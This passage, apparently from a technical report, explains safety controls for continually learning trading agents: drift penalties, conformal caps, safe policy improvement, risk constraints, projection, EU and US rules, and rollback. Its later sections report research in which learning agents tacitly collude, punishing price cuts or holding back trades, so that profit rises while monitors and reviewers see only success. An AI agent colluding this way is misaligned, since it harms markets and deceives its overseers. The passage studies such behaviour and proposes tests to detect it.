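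The trade penalty compares each version with the one just before it, so it limits single updates, as PPO does. Because it penalises changes in trading rather than trading itself, an agent that already trades too much can carry on unless the costs in its reward lead it to trade less. Zhang warns that errors can accumulate even when each step stays within bounds, and calls for monitoring both the KL divergence and the drift in trades.

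Zhang reports that FR-LUX had the highest average Sharpe ratio of the methods tested, and that its average was positive in all four regimes and fell least as trading costs rose. Zhang plots these ratios without giving their values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The 20 test scenarios combine the four regimes with five cost levels, from 0 to 0.5 percent. The test simulates trading costs with a formula. The paper describes steps for handling historical share data, such as including the returns of delisted companies, but doesn't name the dataset, assets or dates, so a reader can't tell whether the prices are real.

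The 20 scenarios contain only four distinct sets of price movements, because changing the cost level changes what the agent pays but not how prices move. Zhang reports an improvement over rival methods in every scenario. Luck alone would produce that result about once in a million tries with 20 independent scenarios, but once in 16 with four. The training also used the same five cost levels as the test.

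The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the trade penalty, because the PPO agent ignored trading costs. Zhang says that removing the penalty made results more sensitive to costs and turnover more variable, again without giving figures. The idea addresses a weakness of KL limits, but there is little evidence that it raises profits.

### Distance from an approved policy

A limit on accumulated drift needs a fixed reference policy. One way to impose it is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

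$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is $\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy buys on calm days with probability 0.60, and buying now earns 20 dollars less than staying out. The new probability of buying is 0.55 if $\beta$ is 100 dollars, 0.36 if it is 20 dollars, and 0.03 if it is 5 dollars.

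A penalty on distance limits warranted and unwarranted changes alike. If the 20 dollars are real, the agent under the strong penalty still buys on 55 percent of calm days, which costs about 2,200 dollars over 200 such days. If the 20 dollars are noise, the agent under the weak penalty abandons a good response for no gain. The owner can't easily tell which case applies, because an average over 250 days of trading has a standard error of about 32 dollars.

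A hard cap poses the same problem, but an operator can at least set it from data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, cap how much more often a new policy may choose an action than a safe reference policy does:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$$

After capping, the method rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table applies this to the trader whose new version buys less on calm days and far more in a crash:

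| | Buys when calm | Buys in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| New policy, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| New policy, $\beta$ = 1 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| New policy, $\beta$ = 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| New policy, no cap | 0.45 | 0.70 |

With $\beta$ at 2, the cap allows the whole change on calm days but blocks most of it in a crash. A cap on the ratio is strictest for actions that the reference policy rarely took, which is often where an untested change is most dangerous.

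The operator states a tolerable rate of violations, and the method sets $\beta$ accordingly. It uses importance sampling to estimate how often the capped policy would break a rule, based on recorded decisions of the safe policy and whether each one broke a rule. It starts with a very low cap and raises it until the estimated violation rate, plus an allowance for a worst-case new observation, would exceed the tolerance. The expected violation rate then exceeds the tolerance by at most a term that grows if replacing a single observation would change the chosen cap.

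Caution can improve performance. Prinster and colleagues used a small language model to search for sequences in an artificial version of biomolecular design. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. A moderate cap slightly improved the results, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

The guarantee depends on the mix of situations and their consequences staying stable, so a shift in the market requires a new calibration. It also holds only on average over situations, so a policy could meet a 5 percent tolerance overall and still break the rule on every day of a rare crash.

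Operators can also loosen any cap by approving a new reference policy. If they do so after every retraining, the cap on total distance becomes another limit on single updates.

### Accepting an update only with confidence

Distance does not show whether a new policy is better. *Safe policy improvement* methods test this directly and keep the old policy unless the evidence for the new one is strong. Most assume a stable environment. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, designed a test called SPIN for environments that change. It works in four steps:

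1. Split the recorded episodes into two sets, one for finding a candidate policy and one for testing it.
2. Use importance sampling to estimate what the candidate and the old policy would each have earned in every past episode.
3. Fit a smooth trend to each series of estimates and extend it to a future episode.
4. Replace the old policy only if the lower confidence limit of the candidate's forecast is above the upper limit of the old policy's forecast.

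The confidence limits come from a *wild bootstrap*. SPIN randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the fitted trend, refits the trend, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting forecasts indicates how uncertain the original forecast is.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. They allowed a 5 percent risk of ending up with a policy worse than the old one. The table gives the actual percentages at four speeds of change:

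| | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Similar test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The second test, which ignored change, was most dangerous when change was slow, because its estimates looked precise although they were already out of date. Faster change made the estimates noisier, so the test seldom reached the confidence needed to replace the old policy. SPIN improved on the old policy by more than this test did whenever conditions changed, but by less when they didn't.

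SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions don't cause the change. An overnight fee increase violates the first assumption, and a trader large enough to provoke a reaction violates the second. A follow-up paper, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023), addresses the second problem. Its example is a robot that earns a reward of 10 for running and 8 for walking, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. A method that treats the decline as external will keep choosing to run. The paper's method, OPEN, estimates how a policy's results would change over time if that policy were in use. It assumes that how actions cause change stays fixed, which may not hold when competitors are also learning.

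Noise is the greater obstacle for a trader. Suppose the estimated daily profits of the old and new policies each have a standard error of 10 dollars, and the errors are approximately normal. SPIN's rule then requires the new policy's estimated profit to be about 39 dollars a day higher. If both estimates come from the same prices and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, a direct test of the difference requires an estimated advantage of only about 7 dollars a day. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also puts its confidence limit on the difference, and it uses the old policy's action wherever the evidence is unclear. In more than 2,000 runs on artificial data, it wrongly accepted a new policy at most 5 percent of the time.

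Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) point out in *CSPI-MT* that tests with too little statistical power return to the old policy too often. In a market, the old policy may be losing value, so keeping it is not necessarily safe. Guarantees can also cover only a short time. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write rules for managing inventory, certifies an improvement within one period but not over a long series of periods.

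An operator can apply the same kind of test to risk. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) estimates a new policy's safety from data collected under the old one, and uses a one-sided t-test to set an upper confidence limit on the risk before release.

### A price on risk

A *constrained decision process* separates the reward from one or more costs, each with its own limit. The agent has to find

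$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. The cost might be the share of days on which the agent loses more than 1,000 dollars, with a limit of 5 percent. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract $\lambda$ dollars from the reward for every such day and adjust this price during training:

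$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The price $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes. If $\eta$ is 1,000 dollars, a violation rate of 8 percent raises the price by 30 dollars, and a rate of 3 percent lowers it by 20 dollars. Training continues until the agent meets the limit or the price settles.

A limit on how often losses occur says little about how bad they are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst cases. If the five worst of 100 days bring losses of 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000 and 4,300 dollars, the CVaR at the 95 percent level is 2,000 dollars. Zhang's method can include it as a penalty, calculated from $N$ sampled losses $L_i$ as

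$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\ L_i - \eta)\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is now a threshold loss. With the threshold at 1,000 dollars, the other four losses exceed it by a total of 5,000. Dividing by 5 and adding the threshold back gives 2,000.

Both kinds of limit depend on the conditions in training. Suppose an agent breaks its loss limit on 1 percent of calm days and 16 percent of stressed ones. If 80 percent of days are calm, the overall rate is 4 percent, below the permitted 5 percent. If half of all days are stressed, the rate rises to 8.5 percent, even though the policy and the dynamics within each type of day are unchanged.

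Limits on tail losses fail in the same way. If the EUR/USD trader's profits are normally distributed, its 95 percent CVaR is about 1,010 dollars a day. If volatility doubles and the policy stays the same, the CVaR rises to about 2,060 dollars. Once a policy is frozen, the penalty weight on the constraint no longer adjusts. In a continual learner the weight does rise, but only after the losses have occurred.

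### Safety, forgetting and return after a change

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such limits hold when conditions change. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps it lost a leg or got one back, while the speed limit stayed the same. In another, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug.

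Some of their agents used Lagrange multipliers or the constrained trust regions of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO). Others used EWC to protect what they had learned in earlier tasks. Safe EWC, their own method, combines EWC with a fixed price by subtracting five times the cost from the reward. The results are averages over five training runs:

| | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
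|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, relative to what the agent gained by learning it. Cost is the number of steps the cheetah spends above the speed limit, or the total tilt of the mug for the arm.

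On the cheetah, Safe EWC cut violations by 95 percent compared with PPO but earned 22 percent less reward. CPO was nearly as safe but forgot far more. No method found as good a compromise on the arm. Safe EWC completed only 14 percent of tasks there, so its low forgetting partly reflects how little it had learned. The arm's costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, and PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average.

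Violations rose when a new task began, although the limits had not changed. CPO's costs jumped both times the arm switched from the faucet to the button. The agent had learned to stay within a limit under one set of dynamics but did not reliably do so under another.

Protecting old parameters was not enough to prevent this. Coursey and colleagues also tried a version of EWC that gave less protection to parameters linked to past violations, but its costs stayed close to those of PPO.

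The placement of the penalty also mattered. When it was moved from the reward to the training loss, the published results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the penalty apparently had no effect. This would happen if the program added the recorded cost to the loss as a constant, since a constant doesn't change the direction of an update. An operator should therefore check that raising the penalty for a risk changes the agent's behaviour.

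These agents knew when each task changed, and the changes were drastic. A trading agent usually has neither advantage. Coursey and colleagues studied only soft limits, which an agent is allowed to break sometimes.

### Projecting actions onto the allowed set

For a limit that the agent must never break, the operator can correct each action before it reaches the market. *Projection* replaces a proposed action $a$ with the nearest allowed one:

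$$a' = \arg\min_{b \in \mathcal{A}}\ \lVert b - a \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed actions. If the EUR/USD trader may hold between −1 and 1 and proposes 1.4, the system sends 1. With several assets, the projection may have to reduce more than one position. Suppose an agent proposes 90,000 dollars in euros and 70,000 in pounds, with a limit of 80,000 on each currency and 120,000 in total. The nearest allowed portfolio is 70,000 in euros and 50,000 in pounds.

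This works whatever the policy has learned, because the correction happens after the policy proposes an action and uses none of the policy's parameters. If a badly trained network proposed a position of 50, the correction would still reduce it to 1. The guarantee holds even if the market changes, training data is scarce or the risk estimate is wrong, but the system must know the agent's true position, including unfilled orders.

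The guarantee covers only what the operator can calculate in advance. Limiting a position to 100,000 dollars does not fix the possible loss, since a 3 percent move against the position loses 3,000 dollars and a 10 percent move loses 10,000. Price changes can also break a limit without any action by the agent. Suppose positions are limited to twice the owner's capital, and the agent holds 100,000 dollars of shares against capital of 50,000. If the shares fall by 5 percent, the position is worth 95,000 and the capital is 45,000, a ratio of 2.11. The agent then has to sell, possibly when few others want to buy.

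An agent can stay within its limits and still trade badly. One that switches between fully long and fully short every day never exceeds its position limit, but it pays 500 dollars a year in fees even at the EUR/USD trader's very low rate. A separate limit on daily turnover would prevent this.

Projection can also conceal policy drift. If an agent's proposals rise from 1.1 to 3 over several months, its position stays at the limit of 1 and its trading record looks unchanged. The drift becomes visible in the market only if someone raises the limit, so the operator should store each proposal alongside the corrected action and track how often the two differ.

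## Limits, approval and rollback for live agents

A limit protects a firm only if someone has chosen its value, decided who may change it and planned what happens when the agent reaches it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires investment firms to set limits before they deploy a trading algorithm. These cover the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues. The regulation doesn't require a limit on distance from an approved policy, so a firm has to add that limit itself.

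### Choosing the limits

Suppose the EUR/USD trader keeps learning overnight, and its owner has approved one stored version as the reference policy. The written limits might look like this:

| | Warning | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | none | 100,000 dollars |
| Loss in one day | 1,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
| Drawdown | 8,000 dollars | 12,000 dollars |
| Orders in one day | 2 | 5 |
| Distance from reference policy, average over regimes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
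| Distance from reference policy, worst regime | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The distances are total variation on the reference states. If profits are normally distributed, a healthy agent loses more than 1,000 dollars on about five days a year, so the 1,000-dollar warning requires little more than a review of the day's trades. The drawdown limit is harder to set. A healthy agent would reach a 12,000-dollar drawdown about once every eight years on average, while an agent with no edge would reach it in a little over two years. An agent with no edge would trigger the 8,000-dollar warning after about one year, but a healthy agent would also trigger it about every two years.

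The two columns follow a distinction in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator. A *hard block* stops an order, and traders can't override it on their own. A *soft block* warns traders at a lower threshold, and they may dismiss the warning. ESMA also expects firms to apply size limits both to a large order as a whole and to the small orders an algorithm splits it into. Without a limit on the whole order, a faulty loop could send a hundred small orders that each pass the check.

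### Releasing a new version

A new version is first tested away from the live system on the reference states, stored price histories that include a crash, and deliberately faulty data. RTS 6 requires a separate testing environment, and the algorithm has to keep working in stressed markets or let staff switch it off.

The new version then runs in *shadow mode*, where it receives live data and proposes trades, but the system doesn't send them. This can reveal a late data feed or a difference in input scaling that tests on stored data would miss. Shadow mode is a poor test of profit because, after 20 days, the EUR/USD trader's average daily profit has a standard error of about 113 dollars, compared with an expected profit of 32 dollars. It also can't show how other traders would have reacted to the orders.

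Starting with a small allocation tests the agent in real trading while limiting losses. With a tenth of the usual capital, the agent loses a tenth as much on a bad day, but the owner doesn't learn any faster whether it has an edge, because the Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the size of the account. A small trial can also overstate how well the agent would perform with more capital, because larger orders move prices more. Under the square-root rule for price impact, making orders ten times as large roughly triples the impact cost per share.

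Finally, under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must approve the release. The firm must also record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

### One alarm, from signal to decision

Responses to an alarm can include, in order of severity, investigating it, freezing the agent's learning, reducing its positions, restoring a stored version and halting the agent completely. The system can take minor, reversible steps automatically, but people need to decide on more disruptive ones unless a hard limit requires immediate action.

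Suppose the routine check on a Wednesday night finds that the newest version would buy in a crash with probability 0.41, compared with 0.05 for the approved version. The distance in that regime is therefore 0.36, above the hard limit of 0.30. The distance is only 0.03 on calm days and zero on stressed days, so the average across the three regimes is 0.13. Profits look normal because there has been no crash. The agent holds euros worth 80,000 dollars.

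The system immediately stops the learning, keeps the new version from trading and saves its parameters, scaling statistics, open orders and recent observations. Because this agent trades once a day, staff have until the next day's decision to find the cause.

They first check the alarm by running the approved version on the reference states again. It gives exactly the stored probabilities, so the test data and software are sound. They then run the new network with the approved version's input scaling. It still buys with probability 0.41, so the network has changed.

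The recent data contain no crash, so the agent has had no new experience of one. When staff replay a stored crash, the new version loses more than the approved one, so they conclude that the drift is unwarranted.

Staff still have to choose a replacement. Last Friday's version is within the limits, but its probability of buying in a crash had already risen to 0.25. The approved version is older and might be stale, but it has kept running in shadow mode, so staff can see how it would have traded in recent weeks. They find nothing alarming, restore it and record their reasons.

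If a policy is stale because the market has changed, restoring an older version would be the wrong response, because that version is likely to suit the new market even less. When falling profits trigger an alarm, the firm may therefore need to reduce the agent's positions while retraining it.

### Open positions and failed rollbacks

RTS 6 requires a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders, but after stopping an agent, the firm still holds any positions the agent has already taken, such as shares or currency. A separate article requires arrangements for managing these positions and for shutting the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

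In the example, the approved version takes over the 80,000 dollars of euros. Starting from that holding, it would keep 30,000 dollars' worth, so it sells the other 50,000 for a fee of 50 cents. The choice is harder for a large fund. Suppose it holds 200 million dollars of shares, and selling them all in one day would cost 0.5 percent, or 1 million dollars. Selling a quarter on each of four days would halve the cost under the square-root rule. But if the shares move by 1 percent a day, the unsold part exposes the fund to gains or losses with a standard deviation of about 1.9 million dollars.

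Selling everything can increase risk. If the agent's trades hedge options held elsewhere in the firm, closing those trades leaves the options unprotected. An agent that buys one share and sells another as a pair may stop after the first trade, and someone then has to complete the pair or undo the first trade. The written procedure should name who takes over each kind of position.

A stored version also has to include everything else that affects behaviour, such as scaling statistics, memory and the surrounding software. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes in August 2012 after installing new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete function, which began sending orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff responded by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the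 old function there too and made the problem worse. Knight's software was not a learning agent, but firms that use one can make the same mistake if they never rehearse a rollback.

### What the law requires

Besides testing and approval, RTS 6 requires an annual validation by the firm's risk function, and senior management must approve the validation report. The firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm, and alerts must be generated within five seconds of a relevant event. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated person re-enables it.

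In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA treats RTS 6 as the governing text. It adds that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The UK has kept its own version of RTS 6, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supplements with conduct rules, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains. CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the FCA found most of the trading firms it reviewed understood their duties, but that compliance varied significantly.

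The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these systems, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule covers the orders that reach the market, so it has no specific requirements for retraining the policy that generates them.

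US banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance. It recommends, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, validating models before first use and continuing to monitor them. It sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors can act against unsafe practices.

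The Federal Reserve excludes "agentic AI" from this guidance without defining the term. A reinforcement-learning trader chooses and carries out actions, so a bank could argue that it is excluded. But the guidance covers other AI models, and a small Q-learning agent is more like a traditional statistical model than an assistant built on a language model. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems, so the exclusion doesn't justify skipping validation.

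The UK has chosen not to write separate rules for AI in finance. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* describes the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk for banks as technology-neutral, with some factors specific to AI. In October 2026, the FCA added examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*.

### When an updated agent becomes a new model

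These rules assume that people change an algorithm at identifiable moments, but a continual learner may change every night, and nobody can sign the record as the person who made the change.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Read literally, this definition covers almost every update of a neural network, so a person would have to approve the EUR/USD trader each morning. A firm could instead define the model as the learning rule, which never changes, and would then need only one approval, however far the policy moved.

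In its guidance, ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A workable compromise could therefore be to approve the learning rule together with a maximum distance from the last tested version, and to treat any version beyond that distance as new.

In the earlier series of models, the probability of buying on calm days fell from 0.60 to 0.45 in five equal steps. With a maximum distance of 0.10, the fourth successor would need a new test because its probability, 0.48, is 0.12 below the first model's. The maximum should apply to each regime separately, and the firm should also retest after any change to the reward, the inputs or the permitted actions. This rule is one reasonable reading of ESMA's guidance, but no regulator has prescribed it.

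### When higher profit is the problem

The hardest behaviour to detect is one that raises profit by weakening competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents that could not communicate set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. In the main experiment, two agents each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged. With costs of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price maximising joint profit was about 1.92.

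Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the profit under perfect collusion. Across learning settings, $\Delta$ was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. In a representative case it was 85 percent with two agents, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. For two agents, 85 percent means a profit about 44 percent above the competitive level.

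The agents also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. A price cut therefore brought a short gain followed by a period of lower profit.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar result in a simulated financial market. Their Q-learning traders have private information about an asset's value and trade repeatedly alongside noise traders, a market maker and investors who respond little to information. The agents learn to react too weakly to their information, which raises their profits but makes prices less informative and the market less liquid.

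Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 10 dollars more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price they pay by 1 dollar.

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $6.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $5.00 | $12,500 each |
| Only the first holds back | 2,500 and 3,750 | $6.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

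When both hold back, each earns 12.5 percent more with a position 25 percent smaller. Because profit rises and risk falls, no limit in the owner's table triggers an alarm, and a monitor that tracks only reward would record this as the agent's best period.

Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms that explain why neither trader in the last row deviates. When noise trading is low and inattentive investors are common, the agents learn *price-trigger strategies*, in which an unexpected price move leads them to trade more aggressively for a while. In other conditions, the mechanism is "over-pruning", in which bad luck makes aggressive trades look unprofitable, so the agents stop trying them and never correct the mistake.

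#### How far the results carry

The price in the example moves only half of the way to the share's true value, instead of two thirds, whether or not the cause is called collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to that word because Dou and colleagues report no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair and affects liability, since competition law usually requires some form of agreement or coordination.

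The design of the simulations is a more serious concern. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), which uses the term "pseudo-collusive", points out that the market makers in Dou and colleagues' model set prices by a fixed rule. In real markets, many firms both provide liquidity and speculate, and they can change how they trade, so a rival might learn to exploit the agents' caution and make them abandon it.

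Learning was also slow. In Calvano and colleagues' representative case, the agents needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their strategies settled. At one price a day, this would take more than 2,300 years. Firms could train agents in simulation, but the agents would then face different rivals in the real market from those they had trained against. Newer algorithms have weakened the objection about speed. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work in which the actor-critic method SAC reached high prices after much shorter training.

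Neither study shows that agents in live markets collude, but a firm can still check its own agent for both mechanisms.

#### Testing for it

A firm can test whether its agent punishes price cuts by adding reference states in which a rival has just made one. Calvano and colleagues' agents had 15 prices and a memory of one round, which gave only 225 possible states, so an auditor could inspect every response. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* also tests responses to a rival's price rises, and its agent generally followed rises as well as cuts. If an agent cut its price after any change, that would suggest poor training more than collusion.

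This test misses over-pruning, which involves no punishment. To detect it, the firm can force the agent to place larger orders in a simulation while keeping its rivals' policies fixed. If the larger orders earn more, the agent has been placing smaller orders than would maximize its own profit. The result depends on how well the simulated rivals match the real ones.

Measuring distance from the reference policy helps only if the agent began holding back after it was approved. If it learned to hold back in training, the reference policy has the same fault and the measured drift is zero. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that firms that train similar agents on similar data may share errors. Comparing the agent with a competitor's might therefore not reveal the problem either.

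### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Regulators increasingly doubt that human review of individual actions can keep automated systems safe. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the European Central Bank's 2026 Sintra forum that relying on a person to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). Her concerns included agents whose objectives drift and agents that all respond to the same trigger in the same way. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and the international Financial Stability Board put more weight on overall accountability.

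Some banks and insurers share these doubts. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants argued that understanding a complex model's inner workings was no longer enough to approve it. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

Nasdaq's model makes 780 decisions about each stock in a normal trading day. Nobody could review these one by one across hundreds of stocks, but a person can examine one retrained version a week. Under RTS 6, people already authorise updates, respond to alerts and re-enable a strategy after an automatic stop.

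Review at these points still depends on the evidence the reviewer sees. Someone who sees only that profit rose by 12.5 percent and positions shrank by a quarter will probably approve the colluding trader. The reviewer also needs the results of the forced price cuts and larger orders, and the authority to reject a profitable version.

A reviewer at one firm cannot see whether many firms' agents are about to sell at once. Breeden said the Bank and its partners were considering safeguards that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. A halt would prevent further automated selling but also leave every firm holding its positions until trading resumed.
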